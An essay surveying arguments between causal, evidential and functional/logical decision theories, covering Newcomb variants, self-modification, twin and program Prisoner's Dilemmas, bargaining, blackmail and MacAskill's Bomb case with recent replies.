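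Fairness is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the FDT agent always loses and others may win. The two regard this as unfair but have no general rule that excludes it. Schwarz objects that a causal theorist won't accept even Newcomb's problem as fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. He calls the reading of fairness that favours FDT "tailored to FDT". Yudkowsky says each theory has its own class of fair problems, but argues that LDT's is wider and includes nearly all of CDT's.

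Other philosophers have tried to make the comparison fair by considering only agents with equal opportunities. As Spencer explains, Ian Wells and other two-boxers define an agent's opportunities as what it could have got by acting differently. Among people facing a full box, those who take both are $1,000 richer, and the same is true among people facing an empty one. Ahmed counts a prize as an opportunity if the agent's confidence of getting it varies with what the agent intends to do. By that measure, everyone in Newcomb's problem has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are richer. Spencer objects that you could then improve people's opportunities just by deluding them about what hard work will bring.

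He also describes a case in which this dispute doesn't matter. In Frustrating Boxes, you can take an envelope containing $40, or box A, or box B. A reliable predictor put $100 in whichever box she expected you not to take, or tossed a coin to choose the box if she expected you to take the envelope. People who take the envelope get $40, and people who take a box almost always get nothing. Yet a CDT agent at equilibrium values each box at $50 and rejects the envelope. The agent can't use Rachel's excuse, because everyone has equal opportunities by both measures.

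"Getting more utility" also has several meanings. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares use it to mean what FDT agents gain over their lives, the average gain from facing one dilemma repeatedly, and what an agent would get in worlds other than its own. Lifetime gains depend on how the world treats FDT agents. If people burned them at the stake, you would want your child to follow another theory. The best procedure for a real person would also be a collection of rough rules rather than causal, evidential or functional decision theory.

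Demski's standard, expected utility according to the prior, is more exact. MacAskill objected that if you once thought you preferred avocado sandwiches and have since found you prefer hummus, your prior still favours avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like. This answers the objection, but Demski and Schwarz still disagree about what to test. Demski wants every decision problem to specify how agents come to face it, and he judges the agents on the whole process. Schwarz would compare results across many decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", and thinks selfish CDT agents would generally do better. He admits that he cannot prove his test is the right one.

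Defenders of LDT also don't always recommend the choice that goes with the best average outcome. People who pet the cat in the toxoplasmosis problem are ill more often than people who don't, but Yudkowsky still recommends petting it. Levinstein and Soares discuss a case of Joyce's in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot at a tyrant but also makes them miss. On Joyce's figures, those who shoot lose about 17 units on average, and those who don't shoot lose nothing. In the version that Levinstein and Soares work out, FDT recommends shooting, and they attribute any worse average among shooters to factors outside FDT's control. Rachel explains her empty box in much the same way. Average wealth therefore can't decide between the theories until we settle which correlations matter.

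A causal theorist can therefore deny that Newcomb's problem is a fair test, but must then accept that rational people will predictably do worse whenever others can foresee their choices. Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) makes this look absurd. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into wall sockets that predict whether he will. If a socket predicted that he would, he gets a shock either way, but a slightly worse one if he doesn't touch it. If it predicted that he wouldn't, it plays a pleasant tune if he touches it and does nothing otherwise. Touching is better whatever the socket predicted, but only people who reason like Causey get shocked.

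In the next scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to give a visitor a painful shock for the visitor's own good. A device predicted her decision last week and, if it expected her to refrain, gave the visitor twenty shocks then. Elga says the two situations differ only in superficial details. An LDT agent would avoid Causey's sockets but would shock the visitor, because the device was predicting the agent's choice. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that newcomers comparing the theories would see nothing in favour of CDT. Elga suspects that intuition misleads us in at least one of the scenes.

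### Would a CDT agent want to remain one?

Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent that hears about Omega's visit in advance. It would pay $100, or even $100,000, to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. After Omega has made its prediction, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Economists usually treat paying for a change and then paying to undo it as a sign of irrationality.

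Suppose the agent can rewrite its own decision algorithm at 7 a.m., and Omega will make its prediction at 9 a.m. If Omega scans the agent's brain at 8 a.m., the rewrite will affect the scan, so the agent wants its later self to take one box. If Omega scanned the agent's brain at 6 a.m., the rewrite comes too late to affect the scan, so the agent wants its later self to take both. Yet Omega predicts equally well in either case, since it can work out from the 6 a.m. scan how the agent will rewrite itself. Yudkowsky calls the resulting theory Son-of-CDT. It is roughly LDT for correlations that arise after 7 a.m. and CDT for those that arose before.

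On this view, CDT needs one account of what to do now and another of which algorithm to want for later, while LDT uses one principle for both. Yudkowsky does not think this consistency is enough by itself. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option would also choose its own decision theory, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal" and "logical".

Simon Burgess defends the change of mind. His 2004 paper *The Newcomb Problem* divides the problem into two stages. Until the predictor has gathered her information, you can influence what she puts in the box, so you should commit to taking one box. After that, the evidence favours taking both. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), Burgess adds that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. He compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a fortune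 for intending tonight to drink a mild poison tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce also accepts inconsistency over time as rational. They prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses.

Burgess has a point about the economists' switch, because what the agent can influence changes between the stages. But the agent's goals stay the same, and it can foresee paying first for the assistant and then for the assistant's removal, whereas an LDT agent pays for neither.

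MacAskill proposes judging acts and dispositions separately, both by causal standards. Taking both boxes can then be the right act even if being a one-boxer is the right disposition. He makes a similar distinction with chess, where checkmate defines winning but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. On this view, a rational disposition can produce an irrational act without contradiction.

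This removes the contradiction, but it gives awkward advice to someone who has acquired the best disposition and now faces the boxes. If they follow the disposition, they act irrationally, and if they can easily override it, a good predictor would have noticed. The proposal also seems to keep the 7 a.m. boundary, because a disposition can causally influence only predictions made after the agent acquires it.

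Schwarz questions whether a successful agent needs a new decision theory. An engineer could build a CDT agent that cares about other people, and it would cooperate in many situations where a selfish one would not. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

A causal theorist can thus reject the premise that a rational theory must recommend its own continued use, but must then accept that a CDT agent has to spend resources on commitments that an LDT agent gets without doing so. Anyone who accepts Rachel's answer already agrees that a rational person may wish to be a different type, so the wish to self-modify gives them little new reason to change their mind. And a CDT agent that rewrote itself at 7 a.m. would not fully adopt LDT, since it would still take both boxes whenever Omega had scanned it before then.

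## Is its advice acceptable on cooperation, blackmail and known losses?

Philosophers also judge a decision theory by whether it gives sensible advice in particular cases. Many readers find it attractive that LDT recommends cooperation between people who reason alike, where CDT recommends betrayal. The same reasoning leads an LDT agent to risk ruin rather than pay a blackmailer $1, and even to set off a bomb it can see.

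### Cooperating with a twin

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a version in which you play against a psychological twin. You cannot communicate, but you both know that you reason in the same way from the same considerations.

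| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 each | You get nothing, your twin gets $1,001,000 |
| You defect | You get $1,001,000, your twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

A CDT agent reasons that its choice has no effect on its twin, and that defecting earns it $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that its twin will reach the same conclusion it does, so it compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate too. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin in place of the predictor.

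Causal theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because it is better whatever the twin does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this depends on what you hold fixed. Defecting is better if you hold the twin's act fixed, but cooperating is better if you hold fixed that the two acts match. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral test between the theories.

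The argument for cooperating is weaker when the other player is only similar to you. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) asks what could settle whether a similar person's algorithm would change along with yours. He also imagines a player who is psychologically identical to you until the game begins and then defects. If you cooperate, your algorithms evidently differ, so you should have defected. If you defect, you seem to share an algorithm, so you should have cooperated. A defender can reply that you don't know the other player's move when you choose, so you must rely on probabilities. But Bentham's Bulldog is asking what you have most reason to do given all the facts, and FDT has no clear answer to that.

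### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs avoid some of this vagueness, because one program can read another's code. In Yudkowsky's example, two programs do this before playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Moshe Tennenholtz had shown that a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but under that rule a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation.

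A more flexible program, called FairBot, cooperates if the other program would cooperate with it. If FairBot checked this by running the other program, two FairBots would run each other forever. Yudkowsky's improved version instead looks for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate, and defects if there is none.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate itself, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs find the proof.

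FairBot's one weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot could get $3 instead of $2 by defecting. Yudkowsky compares CooperateBot to a stone with the word "cooperate" written on it. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues built PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. PrudentBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

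Yudkowsky thinks these results strongly suggest that agents who are confident enough of each other's rationality could cooperate just by reasoning about each other's algorithms. But causal theorists can accept the results too. A programmer who submits code for another program to read causally affects what that program does, so a follower of CDT also has reason to submit PrudentBot. The theories disagree about an agent that must choose after the other program has moved. Unlike these programs, people can't read each other's code, and they rarely have anything like a proof of what someone else will do.

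### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A CDT responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who expects this offers $1. An LDT agent playing a CDT agent gets $9 in either role if each knows the other's code. As the responder, it rejects anything less than $9, so the CDT proposer, who foresees this, offers $9.

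Two LDT agents could both try this and end up with nothing. Yudkowsky suggests a compromise. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. If it rejected every lower offer, two agents who disagreed by a cent about what is fair would get nothing. If it accepted every lower offer, proposers would have no reason to offer $5. So it accepts an offer of q dollars, where q is less than 5, with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

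It accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer keeps $6 when the offer is accepted, so it earns about $4.99 on average, just less than the $5 from a fair offer. An offer of $1 is accepted about 55% of the time and earns the proposer about $4.97 on average. If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would average $5 whatever it offered, so the extra 0.01 makes every unfair offer slightly worse for the proposer.

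The same problem arises when there is only one buyer and one seller. If a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town, any price in between benefits both, but they may fail to agree on one. Under Yudkowsky's rule, people with slightly different ideas of a fair price would still trade most of the time. Once someone has offered $4, though, a CDT responder sees no reason to reject it 17% of the time. The rule also takes the fair split as given. Yudkowsky mentions the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains, as a reason for choosing $5, but he says nobody has derived fairness or the bargaining rule from first principles.

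### Blackmail

His treatment of threats is unfinished in the same way. He gives both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma a third option, launching nuclear weapons, which costs each of them $100. An LDT agent could threaten to launch unless a CDT opponent cooperates, then defect and collect $3. If two LDT agents tried this on each other, Yudkowsky suggests, everyone might ignore threats that would also hurt whoever makes them, or the victim might give in 98.8% of the time and launch 1.2% of the time. In the second case, the extortionist would average 0.988 × $3 − 0.012 × $100, or about $1.76, which is less than the $2 from mutual cooperation.

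The essay doesn't derive either outcome from first principles. A rule of ignoring blackmail would also need a definition of blackmail that people can't evade, for instance by changing their preferences so that they actually enjoy launching missiles.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents resist extortion. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz offers a case in which resisting looks foolish. A blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something you did that would ruin you if it became public. She is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and she rarely threatens people who would refuse. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing won't deter anybody else. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, since "Not being blackmailed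 isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

FDT's advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. A policy of paying loses about $1, while a policy of refusing has an expected loss equal to the harm of ruin multiplied by her error rate. If she wrongly threatens one refuser in a million, refusing is better only if ruin is less bad than losing $1 million. But if she is accurate enough, an FDT agent does refuse, and Schwarz's objection applies in full.

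Instead of a new decision theory, Schwarz proposes a CDT agent with different concerns, which can handle both the twin case and blackmail. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's sentence as much as its own stays silent, because silence never increases their combined sentence and reduces it from ten years to two if the twin is also silent. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than submit to her, so blackmailers would learn to leave it alone.

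The proud agent behaves just like the FDT agent, even when the blackmailer has made a mistake and refusing means ruin. Schwarz can consistently call the proud agent rational and the FDT agent irrational, because only the proud agent prefers ruin to submission. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's question of what an agent without such feelings should do. Concern for others is also less selective than PrudentBot's rule. With the dollar payoffs in the first table, an agent that cares equally about both players cooperates even with someone certain to defect, because it prefers the other player getting $1,001,000 to both getting $1,000.

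### Following your father

Schwarz's second example, Procreation, involves no threats. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather live miserably than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, which makes you miserable. A CDT agent with the same father would not have children and would have a much better life.

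The comparison favours the CDT agent because the father follows FDT in both cases. If each father followed the same theory as his child, the CDT agent's father would probably have had no children, and the CDT agent would probably not exist. But this doesn't make FDT's advice easier to accept for someone who already exists. Yudkowsky concedes that such cases are possible. In his example, Omega would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm led agents to pick up a certain $20 bill, whereas a CDT agent picks up the money without harming anyone.

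### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to predict which you would take, and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

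Agents following CDT or EDT take Right. On MacAskill's reading, an FDT agent takes Left, because if its algorithm had output Left, the simulation would have too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks this breaks a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain of your situation and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act with the better outcome.

Judged by the probabilities before you see anything, taking Left is much the better policy. Let D be the loss in dollars that you would consider as bad as this death, and assume that the predictor examined what you would do on seeing the bomb. The expected losses are then:

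Policy of taking Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

Policy of taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Left is better unless D is more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. People take much greater risks of death than one in a trillion trillion to save $100. In a comment under the critique, Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who calls a bet irrational because it lost. Another commenter, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, compares him to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane foolish for boarding it.

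But in Bomb you can still take Right, whereas a gambler can't withdraw a bet that has already lost and passengers can't leave a plane in mid-air. The critic can accept the whole calculation and reply that it applies to choosing a policy before anyone knows where the bomb is, and that once you have seen the bomb, the worlds in which Left is empty no longer matter to you. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge agents by how they do in other possible worlds.

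Demski replies that a decision problem must specify how agents come to face it. Since MacAskill gives the predictor's error rate, the other possible outcomes are part of the problem. If MacAskill had described only a choice between a certain bomb and a certain $100 fee, with no predictor, CDT and EDT would treat it as the same problem, but FDT would treat it as a completely different one. Demski says he mainly wants to show that taking Left is optimal in a coherent sense, "whether or not one agrees with it." He does show this, but a critic who thinks the past is irrelevant once you know exactly what you face has no reason to judge the choice in that sense.

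Critics who accept Guaranteed Payoffs have to apply it elsewhere. Several commenters point out that it forbids the hitchhiker to pay the driver after reaching town. The commenter from Yudkowsky's institute adds a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and owe $1 if you don't, but the predictor pays you for winning only if she predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you back out after losing, so the predictor never pays you and you miss an average gain of 50 cents.

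Bentham's Bulldog accepts this kind of loss and gives a case where the alternative looks worse. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will cut off your own leg for no benefit. Under FDT, you should cut it off, even though you have already been awake for thirty years. This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay but you should keep your leg needs a reason for the difference. The size of the sacrifice isn't a good enough reason, because being awake for thirty years is worth more than a leg.

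### What did the simulation see?

One commenter under MacAskill's critique points out that an updateless agent's choice depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb in Left, it would have taken Left, as anyone would. A bomb in Left would then mean that the predictor had made her very rare mistake, and an updateless agent would take Right like everyone else. The theory recommends Left only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

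In that version, you may not know whether you are the real person or the simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a forum post from August 2025, bases its defence on this. It argues that an FDT agent who takes Left doesn't know that it will burn, because it may be the simulation, in which case taking Left just leads to an empty box and saves $100. The post compares this to a game in which Omega tosses a fair coin and puts you in one of two identical rooms, each with a box. The box holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. You can't tell how the coin landed, so it is no use asking what you should do if it landed tails.

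The post concedes that an agent who could tell it was real would no longer be running the same decision procedure as the simulation, and that someone who takes Left will burn if the predictor has made a mistake. A commenter replies that the predictor might have studied your brain without simulating you. You would then have no reason to think you were a simulation, but the FDT argument for Left would be unchanged. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if the simulation isn't conscious, you can be sure you aren't the simulation, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about saving the real person $100. The commenter's reply seems decisive to me, because FDT's argument for Left depends on the match between the prediction and the choice, so doubts about whether you are real can't defend it in every version of the case.

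### What do the newest defences concede?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* is one of several replies to the critique Bentham's Bulldog published in June 2026. It discusses his example of a predictor who rewards anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent that knows about this reward will take both boxes, even inside a simulation. It loses only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent about which game it is in, and a deception that favours FDT is just as easy to invent. The post therefore claims that FDT does better only in fair problems without deception, and it leaves whether FDT is well defined to specialists. This restriction doesn't exclude Bomb, because the outcome there depends only on how the agent behaves and no deception is needed.

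*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's files and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he first predicts whether it will pay. A company that always refuses is almost never attacked. If the criminal makes a mistake and attacks anyway, the company loses its files, which the post accepts as a consequence of a good policy. According to the post, critics judge the single outcome while defenders judge the policy, and its author doesn't think the word "rational" settles which is correct. On this view, the dispute is an old one in game theory about whether to keep a commitment that is no longer beneficial.

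*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, also from July 2026, makes the largest concession. It restates Bomb so that the predictor, Omega, explicitly predicts what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. It then suggests dropping the claim that taking Left is rational, and saying instead that you should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. This gives the same advice as FDT, but you take Left out of loyalty to your past self. The post admits that this is still counterintuitive, and that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment when their life was at stake. Its author offers this as a framing that critics might accept, but thinks the original view is closer to the truth.

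Critics could accept much of this, since MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog already agree that it can be good to be the kind of person who refuses blackmail. But it gives up the central claim of Yudkowsky's essay, that LDT is the principle of rational choice. It also doesn't give a causal theorist a reason to take Left in every version of Bomb. A commitment can affect only later predictions, and MacAskill's predictor died long ago. The post replies that practically nobody has been predicting us in enough detail for this to matter. That may be true in real life, but if the predictor in Bomb made her prediction before you committed, you have no causal reason to make your commitment cover it.
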